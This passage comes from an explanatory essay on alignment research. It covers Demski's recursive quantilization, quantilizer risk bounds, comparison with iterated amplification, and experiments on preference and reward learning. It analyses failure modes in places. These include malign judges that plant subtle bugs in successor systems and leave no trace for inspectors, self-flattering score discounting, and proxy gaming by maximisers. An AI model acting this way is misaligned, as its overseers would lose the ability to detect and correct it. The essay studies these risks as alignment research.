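where a′ is what a learner with the right prior would need and b′ measures how many ways the candidates can vary. A learner that already has the right prior gains nothing from extra tasks. For a learner without it, the gain can be very large. Baxter's example is a network that learns to recognise one person's face. With a prior that covers only faces, a single photograph would rule out almost everyone else, while a network with the usual general-purpose prior typically needs thousands of examples.

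This model is hierarchical, with data at the bottom, tasks above it and priors over tasks at the top. In such models, a learner can become sure of something general before it knows much about any particular case, which cognitive scientists call the blessing of abstraction. For example, 100 raters might each score one summary before lunch and a comparable one afterwards, with differences that vary between raters by a standard deviation of 1 point. The average difference then has a standard error of only 0.1 points. The assistant knows the average effect of lunch quite precisely because all 100 comparisons inform it, even though it has only one noisy comparison for each rater.

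This is encouraging for Demski, because it shows that a higher level isn't always harder to learn than the one below it. But the effect depends on having many cases to generalise from. The assistant may have thousands of scores to learn from when working out how lunch affects raters. People might give it only a dozen rules for reading scores, which is far fewer examples for learning what makes such a rule good.

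### Why levels may be too different

Levels may not resemble one another as Baxter's tasks do. The guarantee for new tasks assumes that they come at random from the same source as the old ones, as a new Japanese character might. But levels come in a fixed order, and people give feedback only on the lowest levels. Someone who tests a rule at levels 1 to 4 and then relies on it at level 9 is extrapolating, like the engineer who measured the wind near the ground and then built higher.

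There are also very few levels to learn from. Four hundred characters were enough in the experiment, but people can give useful feedback at perhaps three or four levels. Baxter warns that features learned from too few tasks are likely to capture peculiarities of those tasks instead of anything general. Each level does contain many tasks, such as judging accuracy, tone and length at level 2, and learning from these would help the assistant with new tasks at that level. But it would still have only a few examples of moving from one level to the next.

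New tasks also need some labels of their own. Even with perfect features, the network in the example needs about 50 labeled examples before it can perform a new task, and above some level the assistant will have none. The theory covers that case only if the right rule is the same at every level, because then the assistant has nothing new to learn.

Some lessons clearly change between levels. A higher score is normally a reason to prefer a summary at level 1, but at level 4 the assistant must learn that raising its scores is no reason to prefer a learning rule. If it applies the level 1 lesson there, it will make the mistake that level 4 feedback was meant to prevent. Demski recommends even Occam's razor, his main example of a shared rule, only at the levels above the lowest, and the simplest summary of an article is indeed rarely the best one.

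According to Baxter, putting too many tasks into one group can clearly do harm, and experiments support this. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the difference between a learner's errors on its training examples and its errors on new ones. The upper limit on examples per task never rises as tasks are added, but both kinds of error can still be high if no common part suits all the tasks. Baxter adds that it's often unclear whether a task belongs in a group, and suggests looking for methods that would decide this automatically.

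A low average error can also hide a very high error on some tasks. If the learned features allow an average error of 2% on new tasks, up to one task in 20 could still have an error of 40% or more. A company that recognises characters might accept that, but in a system with several levels, one very bad level could spoil the rest, because each level determines how the system learns at the level below. This dependence breaks another of Baxter's assumptions, that what the learner concludes about one task leaves the examples for the others unchanged. If the assistant decides at level 3 to discount scores given before lunch, it changes the evidence it has at level 2.

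For value learning, the most important difference between Baxter's setting and Demski's is how far the labels can be trusted. Baxter's learner has a fixed loss function, and its training and test labels come from the same source. Demski doesn't fully trust either the loss function or the labels. If raters prefer long answers at every level, a learner that shares feedback between levels will need fewer examples to learn that preference, and this counts as a success under the theorem.

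The designers also still have to choose the set of common parts that the learner can consider. Baxter calls this choice the hyper-bias and argues that, although it may seem as hard as choosing the bias directly, it is often far easier. Designers who couldn't name the right features for recognising faces can still specify a large network and let it learn them. He also mentions an extension to hierarchies of any depth. His argument resembles Shah's hope that designers can stop at a rule that is good enough, and it gives some reason to think that choices become easier at higher levels. But the designers still make the highest choice by hand, and Demski wants that choice to be open to correction too.

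### Feedback that people cannot give

Shah doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels. He observed that when people think in general terms, they often overlook things that would be obvious in a particular case. Someone might agree that scores from annoyed raters should count for less, then change their mind on learning that one rater was annoyed because the summary contained a false criminal accusation against her. If people make such mistakes at level 3, their advice at level 6 could be worse than no advice.

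Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, and that people must be able to provide a lot of information at many levels. But he said the system should be able to handle feedback at any level without requiring it at every level. It would accept a comment about level 6 if anyone had one, and otherwise rely on what it had learned at other levels. For example, lessons against wireheading and manipulation should be relevant at every level.

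Shah asked what the point was of handling feedback that never comes. He asked whether Demski would be happy with the same system limited to five levels if it turned out that people could not give feedback at level 6 or above. Shah suspected Demski would not be, and could not reconcile that with the claim that high-level feedback was optional.

Demski replied that it would depend on why people were unable to give it, and that some reasons would significantly change his mind. He then considered the case in which people cannot keep six levels in mind at once. In that case, he said, the system should reason as if it had received the feedback people would have given with a better working memory, provided they agree that a better memory would improve their reasoning. He saw a danger that a system extending the pattern of human feedback in the most obvious way would learn that people give confused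 answers about level 6, and would give confused answers itself. People would have to teach it the difference between imitating their limits and correcting for them.

This answer is reasonable if poor memory is the only obstacle. A person with pencil and paper can follow a longer calculation than one without, and most people would trust the longer calculation. The answer is less convincing if people have no settled views about level 6 to extend. Two equally good ways of improving someone's memory might then lead to different opinions, and the person's existing feedback would not favour either one.

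Demski's other answer was about research strategy. He wants the system to reason at all levels, and the best test he has found for this is whether it can accept feedback at all of them. He compared the aim to Bayes' rule, which is useful partly because it can handle evidence about anything, even though people only ever have certain kinds of evidence. A limit of 1,000 levels would not make the research easier or better, and it would bring back a highest level that nobody could correct, which he considers part of the original problem.

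Shah accepted all this as an aim and agreed that fixing the number of levels would be a mistake. He still wanted to know what the proposal would add to simpler methods, such as learning from people's comparisons. Demski answered that learning from comparisons cannot take account of errors that people acknowledge, such as scoring more harshly before lunch.

Shah and Demski both hope that the levels have a lot in common. If a model trained on ordinary comparisons would apply common sense at every level, as Shah expects, then they do, and feedback on one level informs the others without anyone designing a way to share it. If the levels have little in common, Shah's simpler method and Demski's proposal would both probably work poorly at the levels where people give no feedback.

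### How one mistake can reach every level

Sharing spreads a false lesson just as it spreads a true one. In the self-flattery example, finding the fault at level 3 raised the chance of the same fault at level 4 to 0.82. A mistaken report of the fault would raise it just as much, unless the system allows for such mistakes. If the levels were separate, the mistaken report would affect only level 3.

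Suppose that anything the assistant learns has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If it learns six levels separately and the errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one level will be wrong, but only a one-in-a-million chance that all six will be. If all six depend on one common part, the chance that at least one level is wrong falls to 10%, but the chance that all six are wrong rises to 10% too.

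This matters because higher levels are supposed to catch mistakes at lower ones. With separate learning, there is a 1% chance that level 3 makes a mistake and level 4 fails to catch it, since both must be wrong. If both depend on the same faulty part, the chance is 10%. In this example, sharing makes mistakes less common overall but undetected mistakes ten times as likely.

Labels for one level may not repair the damage. In Baxter's network, those labels can only change how a task combines the shared features. If none of the features records when a rater last ate, no number of labels at level 3 will teach the assistant to allow for hunger. People would have to realise that the shared part of the network was the cause, and then retrain it.

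A mistake can also grow as it passes between levels. If each level passes on 80% of the error it receives, about a tenth is left after ten levels, but if each level makes the error 20% larger, it grows to about six times its original size. Demski hopes that errors will shrink. *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes how the process could go wrong when a system uses its own judgements to choose its later judges. A poor value function may select a poor judge, which supplies another poor value function, and if they are poor enough, nothing in the process will correct them.

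The judges that caused a problem may also be gone by the time people look for it. *Learning Normativity* considers a case in which the first judges are malign. They could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and leave no copies of themselves. People who inspected the finished system would then find nothing to remove, even though every later judge had inherited the bugs.

A fault that affects every level is easier to notice. People who could never evaluate a judgement at level 9 may see the assistant flatter itself at level 2, and correcting the shared cause there would also correct the fault at level 9. This works only for faults that appear at levels people can judge. For example, the assistant might handle hungry raters well and still have a bad way of choosing between theories of learning.

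Designers can test whether sharing is harmful at levels where they have labels. At level 3, for example, they could hold back some of the labels, train one version of the assistant with sharing and another without, and see which predicts the held-back labels better. If sharing makes the predictions worse, they can reduce the sharing between that level and the others. They couldn't run this test at level 9, because they would have no labels there.

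## Recursive quantilization

Recursive quantilization is Demski's most detailed design for learning at every level in one system. He published two versions of it in late 2020. The system picks at random from the better options in a distribution that there is reason to consider safe, instead of searching for the best option. It uses the same method to choose the distribution and the standard for "better". Demski offered the design as a proof of concept because he feared that his criteria for a learner would otherwise look impossible to meet.

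### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer has a value function, which ranks the options and may be wrong, and a safe distribution, which gives each option a probability, such as how likely a careful person would be to choose it. A fraction q sets how hard it optimises. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked options that together make up a share q of the safe distribution, then picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

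The options the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each option's probability by q to make the total 1. No option can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the catastrophic options have a total probability of c under the safe distribution, their total probability after selection is at most c/q. The risk reaches this limit only if the value function ranks every catastrophic option among the best.

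Suppose careful editors write summaries, and one in 10,000 libels somebody. An assistant that picks at random from the 10% its value function ranks highest will libel somebody at most once in 1,000 summaries, however bad that function is. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is once in 100. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), summarising Taylor's work, gives the same limits for expected cost, which is at most ten times or 100 times what it would be if the assistant used the safe distribution directly.

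A quantilizer limits how much more likely an output can become more strictly than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example of a model that exploits heavy-tailed errors, the trained model produced outputs with errors above a million about ten trillion times as often as its base model, but this barely increased the KL penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have made those outputs at most 100 times as likely.

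Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if designers know only that the hidden costs are small on average under the safe distribution. If a strategy makes one option 1,000 times as likely as it is under that distribution, all the harm might lie in that option. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely, and it raises the probability of the options with the highest value. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work. The commenter also suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, drawing N options from the safe distribution and taking the best. The chance that any of the N is a catastrophe is at most Nc, so drawing 100 options has the same limit as q = 0.01.

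Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee for average performance also requires a limit on how much better an option can be than the value function indicates. Suppose the value function misses 1,000 units of good done by each of 1% of the editors' summaries, and 1,000 units of harm done by each of another 1%. These effects average to zero, so the safe distribution looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might keep all the harmful summaries and none of the helpful ones, for an average loss of 100 units. Without a limit on hidden benefits, only copying the safe distribution guarantees anything about average performance. *When to use quantilization* describes the case without this limit as more realistic for a fully general, autonomous task, because a single action can do enormous good or harm. The c/q limit on the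 probability of a catastrophe still holds, since good outcomes elsewhere cannot cancel a catastrophe.

Carey also compared quantilizers with maximisers and imitators in three simple games, using recordings of human play as the safe distribution. The maximisers exploited the proxy in every game. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, so it leaned forward and fell over instead of moving ahead. The quantilizers got higher true scores than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat the imitators only in the robot game, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two, including video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers only approximated the ideal procedure because they had to learn from a limited number of recordings.

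The risk also adds up over repeated choices. If each choice has a risk of up to 0.0001, 1,000 choices have a total risk of up to 0.1. According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend entirely on how designers specify the safe distribution. Recursive quantilization is an attempt to learn that distribution.

### Objects that choose one another

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski wanted a system to use quantilizers to learn the value function, the safe distribution and q. Each of those quantilizers would need its own value function, safe distribution and q, and so on without end. To fit all the levels into one process, he gave every object in the system the same form. Each would be a program or neural network that can supply, on request, an output (such as a summary), a value function, a safe distribution and a q.

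The system makes a new object by drawing three existing ones at random. It runs a quantilizer with the value function from the first, the safe distribution from the second and q from the third. The result is another complete object, so it can help select further objects. If a user wants a summary, the system takes the output from one of the objects and ignores the rest.

Each object depends on three others, and each of those depends on three more, so ten levels of selection need 59,049 starting objects. Demski wants the tree to be deep enough that another level would make no difference. The objects then have a stationary distribution, meaning that if the system draws three at random and uses them to select a new one, the new object has the same distribution as the old ones. This distribution is a fixed point of the process and replaces the infinite series of levels.

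There are many such fixed points, and Demski expects plenty of them to be crazy. For example, objects that value flattery might keep selecting other objects that value flattery. There is also no proof that the process will converge, so he suggests a formal cutoff for cases where it doesn't. Jérémy Perret, one of the essay's reviewers, pointed out that processes that examine themselves can reach different conclusions, and that the result would depend heavily on the initial prior.

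Demski proposes to tell the fixed points apart by the starting distributions that lead to them. A starting distribution gives the probability of drawing each object at the bottom of the tree. The system is uncertain about which starting distribution is right, and it revises this uncertainty when it receives feedback.

The starting objects cannot be judged separately to simplify the task, because they affect one another. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice and records whether the results differ. The results never differ if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but they differ half the time if the coin is fair. Similarly, a mixture of two kinds of starting object can produce something that neither kind would produce alone.

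### How feedback changes the starting point

People can give feedback on any part of an object or on how it judges other objects. The system treats each comment as evidence against objects that conflict with the comment. For the summary assistant, this might work as follows.

| Level | Feedback | Objects that lose support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This summary is bad. | Those that output the summary |
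| 2 | Accuracy matters more than brevity. | Those whose value functions put brevity first |
| 3 | Scores given before lunch should count for less. | Those that favour value functions learned from all scores equally |
| 4 | Do not discount scores merely to flatter the system. | Those that favour judges who make such discounts |

The system then lowers the probability of starting distributions that tend to produce those objects. Demski doesn't give an exact rule, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose two starting distributions are equally likely to be right. Under the first, 40% of final objects put brevity first, and under the second, 10% do. The system treats the feedback as if it had drawn a final object and found that it did not put brevity first. This result has a probability of 0.6 under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second, so the probability of the first falls from 0.5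 to 0.4.

Learning this way takes a great deal of computation, because the system must build a large tree and run it many times for every starting distribution it considers. But one comment can affect all the levels, since the same objects are used at every level. People can also give process-level feedback by labelling suspicious code, which trains value functions to give low ratings to any object that contains similar code.

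However, a comment about learning does not change how the system interprets later comments. Someone has to decide in advance how to translate feedback into evidence against objects, and that translation stays the same whatever the value functions learn. Demski considered this the design's most significant problem because he wanted a system that could reinterpret feedback. Perret thought the essay had left the meaning of feedback and learning too unclear to start adding layers of them. The reviewers also noted that a single learner for all levels can work only if the levels contain a finite amount of useful information in total. If each higher level kept supplying feedback that mattered more than the last, no finite amount of learning would be enough.

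### Why a malign start is hard to correct

The malign judges described earlier, which plant subtle bugs and leave no copies of themselves, would be starting objects in this design. If a starting distribution consists mostly of them, people who later look for the source of the bugs can tell the system that such objects are bad. But the system evaluates a starting distribution by the final objects it produces, and this one produces no malign objects, so the feedback has no effect. People could instead rule out malign objects in the starting distribution. This would remove the ones they named, but the system would learn nothing about similar ones. Feedback on a later object also counts against whatever selected it, but nothing selected the starting objects.

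Demski's only solution was to restrict the process to starting distributions that are already stationary. Anything present at the start would then also be present at the end, so malign objects could not vanish. Feedback against them would count against every object that helps to select them. But he didn't know how to find stationary distributions without running the process, which might mean running malign code. Even a very improbable object is dangerous if it exploits the computer when the system runs it.

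### Question-answering systems

*Recursive Quantilizers II* replaces the four-part objects with question-answering systems. A user can ask such a system for a summary, and the design can query it for a value function for judging other question-answering systems or for a safe distribution of those systems. Demski had no better idea for learning q, so this version doesn't include questions about q and may keep q fixed.

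People supply a safe initial distribution of question-answering systems and a loss function for judging them. The loss function can be crude. For example, it might turn people's explicit scores into a number for each system and ignore their written comments. The feedback would include many examples of people answering questions, which give the systems their general knowledge. It would also include examples of code and reasoning that people have labelled "ok" or "bad", some made up to show what a dangerous system looks like.

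The process then alternates between two operations.

1. Quantilizing: the design selects from the better systems in the safe distribution, which gives a new distribution of systems.
2. Distilling: it trains a cheaper model to imitate that new distribution, because an exact calculation would soon become too slow.

The next round draws two systems from the distilled model, one to provide a value function and the other a safe distribution, and quantilizes again. In the ideal version, this repeats until another round would change nothing. A system from a separate branch of the tree judges each one, and may detect mistakes that the judged system would miss, unless both branches share the same fault.

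Later value functions have access to all the feedback, including the written comments that the starting loss function ignored. Unlike the four-part objects, they can therefore reinterpret what people said. The starting loss function supplies the literal first reading, and the system returns to that reading whenever people restart the system.

The result depends on how much feedback is available at the start. With very little, the systems have too little information to choose good successors, and repeated rounds produce nonsense. With a moderate amount, Demski fears a high risk of systems that are capable but malign. He expects the rounds to lead reliably to good systems only above some higher threshold. People would have to alternate between adding feedback and running more rounds without knowing where these thresholds are. If they run too many rounds too early, the system may stop responding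 to their feedback.

### Comparison with iterated amplification

This alternation comes from iterated amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A human answers questions with help from the current AI system, and training produces a faster system that imitates the assisted human. The human then uses the new system to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The goal is to approximate a very large tree of humans, each of whom can pass parts of a question to others who can do the same.

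Recursive quantilization replaces the assisted human in Christiano's scheme with a quantilizer. In Christiano's scheme, a human decides at every stage how to use the system. Demski thinks this plausibly makes the system safer and more willing to accept correction, but it may limit what the system can do, since a human has to break every problem into manageable parts. Demski wants the system to be able to improve on human ways of reasoning, as long as people's own views about good reasoning support the improvement.

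Some readers asked whether giving the humans in the tree better advice would achieve the same result, but Demski doubted it. The tree is safe only if its humans follow restrictions, such as never simulating an unrestricted search through a huge set of hypotheses, and nobody has written down all the restrictions they would need. These restrictions may also rule out useful knowledge. A model trained on enormous amounts of text may learn concepts that no human has, and humans who must understand every step cannot use them. Question-answering systems could learn such concepts from the same data.

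The systems might still be unable to use the concepts, because people may teach them to reject any reasoning that nobody can verify as safe. Demski answers that this would happen only if no reasoning that people approve of, even after many rounds of improvement, could justify using the concepts. In that case, he argues, no robustly aligned method could use them either. His answer seems too strong because it assumes that his process would find every improvement people could endorse, when limitations of the process itself might cause it to miss some.

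Iterated amplification also handles feedback at many levels, as Demski acknowledged in the discussion of his essay. People can train the system to answer questions about values, about how to learn values and about how to answer those questions. The system benefits from this feedback only if the human thinks to ask, but it need not search for high-scoring options, which may make it safer. Demski also conceded that both iterated amplification and recursive quantilization may need to start with a very competent system. If people could already build and align that system, they might not need either scheme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made this criticism of iterated amplification.

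### How the risk compounds

A quantilizer's guarantee covers only a single selection, so it weakens when recursive quantilization repeats the process. Suppose a catastrophe has probability c of one in a million under the safe distribution, q is 0.01, and each round's output serves as the next round's safe distribution. After n rounds, the risk is at most c/qⁿ, a bound that reaches 1 after three rounds and then no longer rules anything out.

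| Round | Limit if each output is the next safe distribution | Total limit if each round adds half as much risk as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000175 |
| All further rounds | No limit | Below 0.0002 |

A limit of 1 on the probability of catastrophe rules nothing out, because every probability is at most 1. Catastrophe might still be avoided, but the quantilizers no longer give any reason to expect this. A larger q only delays the point at which the limit reaches 1. With q = 0.5, this happens after 20 rounds.

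If the value function never changed, taking the best 1% of the best 1% of the best 1% would be the same as taking the best millionth in a single step, and a quantilizer that selective would have no guarantee. Several rounds can improve on a single step only if the value functions or safe distributions get better along the way. In the design, each round gets a new safe distribution from a question-answering system, and that distribution could be safer or more dangerous than the last.

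Demski sketched a more hopeful story in which each round very probably produces better value functions and safe distributions. Later systems can therefore recognise and actively avoid catastrophes that earlier ones could only guard against by optimising gently. The risks of the rounds still add up, but the total stays small if they shrink fast enough. The last column of the table shows the case in which the risk halves each round.

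To justify that halving, designers would need to show that the safe distribution improves fast enough. The second round may add at most 0.00005 to the probability of a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, this requires a safe distribution in which catastrophes have a probability of at most 0.0000005, half the original figure. That probability would have to halve again in each later round, reaching about one in a billion by the eleventh. Testing could not confirm this for many rounds. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in two million, testers would need about six million trials without a catastrophe, and they would have to be able to recognise one. Each further round would double the number of trials.

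Designers could get the same halving for a while by doubling q each round, so that the system optimises more and more gently. But q would pass 1 in the eighth round, and a quantilizer with q = 1 applies no selection. Alternatively, the value function could become accurate enough about catastrophes to rank them outside the best 1%. The designers would then be relying on the value function, and the quantilizer was supposed to make that unnecessary.

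The improvement must also be nearly certain. If a failure to improve led to disaster, a failure rate of 0.1% per round would add ten times the total risk of the first round. Demski admitted that it isn't clear how to argue for an improvement of the required size. One commenter compared the problem to evolution, in which an organism cannot change itself much within a generation, but there are few limits on what a species can become over many generations.

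### Drift and the rarity of good systems

Randomness protects a quantilizer from errors in its value function, but in a recursive design, one bad draw early in the tree can start the succession of poor judges described earlier. How far the damage spreads depends on how well a selection can work despite a poor value function or safe distribution.

Suppose each selection uses two systems, and 0.1% of the starting systems are poor. If one poor input is enough to spoil a selection, the share of poor systems roughly doubles at each level and reaches about 64% after ten levels. If both inputs must be poor to spoil it, the share falls to one in a million after one level and soon becomes negligible. Between these extremes, the share shrinks whenever a selection with one poor input succeeds more than half the time. This example ignores new mistakes that arise along the way, but it illustrates what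 Demski means by a basin of attraction, a region in which the process corrects small errors instead of enlarging them. The starting distribution has to put the process inside that region with very high probability.

Good systems may also be much rarer than dangerous ones. A random neural network is almost never a capable question-answering system with acceptable values, so the quantilizer must be very selective to find one. Demski argues that many other systems have equally coherent values that are very different from people's, and would be catastrophic. If one random system in a billion is good and one in ten million is dangerous, then q must be about one in a billion, and c/q is about 100. The safe distribution again provides no protection, and safety depends entirely on whether the value function can reject the dangerous systems.

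Demski's remaining doubts are about how the system would reason. Each round rebuilds its idea of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, so nothing guarantees that the system's views stay consistent over time. It might accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. Each selection also produces a single system that must be good at everything, when a collection of experts on different subjects might do better. Because the design centres on optimisation, it has no obvious place for beliefs about the world or for revising them given new evidence.

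### Repairs that Demski proposed

In the discussion of the second version, Demski suggested drawing new candidates from systems similar to the current one, instead of from random neural networks. The quantilizer would then only have to improve a system that was already good. Good systems would no longer need to be common in general, as long as small changes to a good system were rarely catastrophic.

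A small change is hard to define. Changing a few of a network's parameters might reverse its values, so Demski prefers to compare systems by their answers. But even one different answer can be disastrous. For example, a system might keep its value function almost intact but add a preference for successors with the opposite values. The designers could also require its successors to give similar answers, then the successors of those successors, and so on. Each requirement catches more of these delayed changes but makes suitable candidates harder to find. To resemble the current system, candidates also need to have the same form, so people would have to start with something like a large neural network rather than simple code they could check.

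He also proposed that the process continue only if each new system is better than all the previous ones. A new system might have to improve in several respects at once, such as its answers, the safety of its reasoning and the quality of the value functions it proposes. This rule gives up some ability in return for less drift.

One such requirement could be that each round halves the chance of catastrophe. This would limit the total risk, but only if the estimates of that chance were right. Earlier systems make those estimates, so the first system must already be good at judging catastrophic risk, and a single bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe. Demski said he had not worked out the details and that the proposal might not be a good one.

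### Scoring the design against its own criteria

Demski scored the four-part objects against nine criteria in *Learning Normativity*, and the middle column of the table follows his assessment. The last column takes account of his claims for the question-answering version and the problems he found in it.

| Criterion | Four-part objects | Question-answering systems |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback deserves complete trust | Addressed only indirectly | Later systems can learn to discount bad feedback |
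| Uncertain feedback | Missing but easy to add | People can build it into the starting loss function |
| Reinterpretable feedback | Failed | Met in the ideal version, at risk in practice |
| No perfect loss function | Largely met | Depends on controlling the compounding risk |
| Learning at all levels | Largely met | Met, except perhaps for q |
| Between-level sharing | Expected, but not explained | Plausible pathways, no test |
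| Process-level feedback | Largely met | Met if people can understand the systems' reasoning |
| Whole-process feedback | In doubt for the starting objects | Met, according to Demski |
| Generalising from process-level feedback | Largely met, except at the start | Met in principle |

The original score for "no perfect loss function" seems too high. It depends on the protection quantilizers provide, which the compounding risk can remove in either version. The score for whole-process feedback is harder to judge. People still write the starting loss function by hand, and it determines how all their feedback is interpreted in the first round. But the starting loss function doesn't adapt, and Demski's criterion covers only the parts that do.

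Neither version was tested in an experiment or proved to converge to something good. Demski ended the second post suspecting that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. None of the later titles in his series mentions them, and in 2024 he described complete feedback in terms of logical induction instead. Logical induction makes beliefs central, which recursive quantilization did not, and its market combines many traders, each of which can be right about only some questions.

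## Experiments with feedback at more than one level

Demski's designs remain untested, but existing experiments bear on two of their assumptions. The first is that feedback about judging makes a system a better judge. The second is that what a system learns in one place reduces the feedback it needs elsewhere.

### Savings from earlier tasks

The need for feedback falls most clearly when systems learn what people want in a new task after practising on related ones. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used simulated houses in which an agent had to walk to a place, or fetch an object and carry it somewhere. The agent had to infer the reward function for each new task from five demonstrations.

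Their method uses about 1,000 practice tasks to find a good starting point for learning. Let θ be the initial settings of the network that calculates rewards. For each practice task, the method adjusts these settings slightly to fit a few demonstrations:

φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L measures how badly the network explains the demonstrations, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The method then tests the new settings φ on other demonstrations of the same task and adjusts θ to improve the results. It therefore chooses a θ from which the network learns well, rather than one at which it already performs well. Without any demonstrations of a new task, the network led to success only 21% of the time. The table shows success rates for new tasks in familiar houses after five demonstrations.

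| Starting point | Walking to a place | Fetching and carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary training on the practice tasks | 83.7% | 37.3% |
| Settings chosen for quick learning | 90.7% | 52.3% |

Xu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 77.3% for their method, compared with 65.4% for random settings. The 77.3% looks too high. Judging from the totals for the other methods, about half the tasks involved fetching, and with that mix their method would succeed about 72% of the time, which is still more often than random settings.

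Ordinary training on the practice tasks gave worse results than no practice. This fits Baxter's warning that grouping tasks can do harm, and it shows that sharing does not always help, even when the tasks are related. The benefit of sharing also shrinks as data accumulates. In a second, simpler environment, a network that started from random settings caught up once it had 20 demonstrations.

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applied the same idea to comparisons, in which someone watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. An earlier method needed up to 50,000 comparisons for some tasks. After training on ten tasks, the new method learned six others with a twentieth as much feedback as the earlier one, and it succeeded nearly every time on almost all six.

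That factor of 20 counts only the comparisons for the new tasks, and those came from a program that knew the true reward. The practice tasks also needed labels. With real people, Hejna and Sadigh found that the comparisons most informative to the learner were often between clips people could not tell apart, so they let people skip such questions and asked more random ones. If the most informative questions are already this hard to answer at level 1, they may be much harder at level 4.

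Sharing can mislead, as it did when a robot had to close a door. The robot could do this by driving its arm into the door, but the practice tasks had taught the reward model to favour grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that practice constrained the model too much here. They also expect that starting afresh would work better when a new task is very unlike the practice tasks.

An experiment by Hejna and Sadigh gives some support to Demski's proposal to restart the system whenever people add feedback. Each time new comparisons arrived, they reset the reward model to its state after practice and retrained it on all the comparisons so far. A version that continued from its current state did worse, but it also used a different update rule, so restarting may not explain the whole difference.

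Both studies use feedback only at level 1, and the savings pass between tasks at that level. The results support the theory of sharing between tasks, but they don't show that savings would also pass between levels, because a new kind of door is much more like an old kind than a rule for reading scores is like a summary.

### Learning how people err

Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment at level 3. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data, so that its designers would not have to guess them. Shah later questioned whether systems need to learn at every level.

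The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated people moving through small mazes towards rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were overconfident, too cautious, unable to see distant rewards or easily tempted by nearby ones. Half also chose moves with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned the planner, the part of a person that turns wants into actions.

Shah and colleagues tried two ways of learning how a person plans. In the first, the system learned a planner from 7,000 mazes in which it knew the person's rewards, then used that planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the system never knew the rewards. It started with a planner trained to imitate perfect planning, then adjusted the planner and its estimates of the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by pursuing the rewards each method inferred, averaged over all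 12 kinds of people.

| How the system interprets behaviour | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since nothing steered that system away from absurd combinations of planner and reward. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the people planned perfectly and the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of their moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. Designers who chose among the five methods by testing their predictions would have chosen this one, even though it learned almost nothing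 about what people wanted.

The learned planner also had a drawback, because a neural network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues compared it with an exact planning calculation that assumed people plan well. The exact calculation did better for all six kinds of people without noise, even when those people were biased. The learned planner did better for five of the six kinds with noise, often by a wide margin. They concluded that systems would need a middle ground between learning biases and assuming them, at least until neural networks became better planners.

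This is evidence that a system can learn part of its interpretation model and apply it to new cases. But the people were simulated, and the method assumes that a person errs in the same way in every maze. To use it for the summary assistant, designers would need a set of summaries whose quality they already knew. They could use the raters' choices on those summaries to measure how much the raters favoured length, and correct for it elsewhere. The accuracy of the correction would depend on how well the designers had judged the first set.

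### A model that judges its own judgements

Developers of language models often use one model to score another's answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives a single model three roles. As an actor it answers questions, as a judge it scores the answers out of 5, and as a meta-judge it compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. In the terms of the summary assistant, the judge works at level 2. The meta-judge performs only part of level 3, because it decides how well a judgement follows a fixed scoring guide but doesn't decide what people's feedback means.

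The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and first used human rankings to train it to judge answers. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged each answer 11 times. Training then moved it towards its better answers and, in the first two rounds, towards the judgements that the meta-judge ranked higher. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model only on its answers.

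In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. Agreement is how often the model's scores ranked answers the way people did.

| Round | Win rate, judge trained | Win rate, judge not trained | Agreement with people, judge trained | Agreement with people, judge not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
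| 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The final win rate is 4 points higher with judge training. Most of that gap opened in round 4, two rounds after the researchers stopped training the judge, so it is hard to tell how much improved judging contributed. On a second, harder set of questions, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The answers clearly improved in both versions, but the judge's agreement with people rose for one round and then fell back to where it began.

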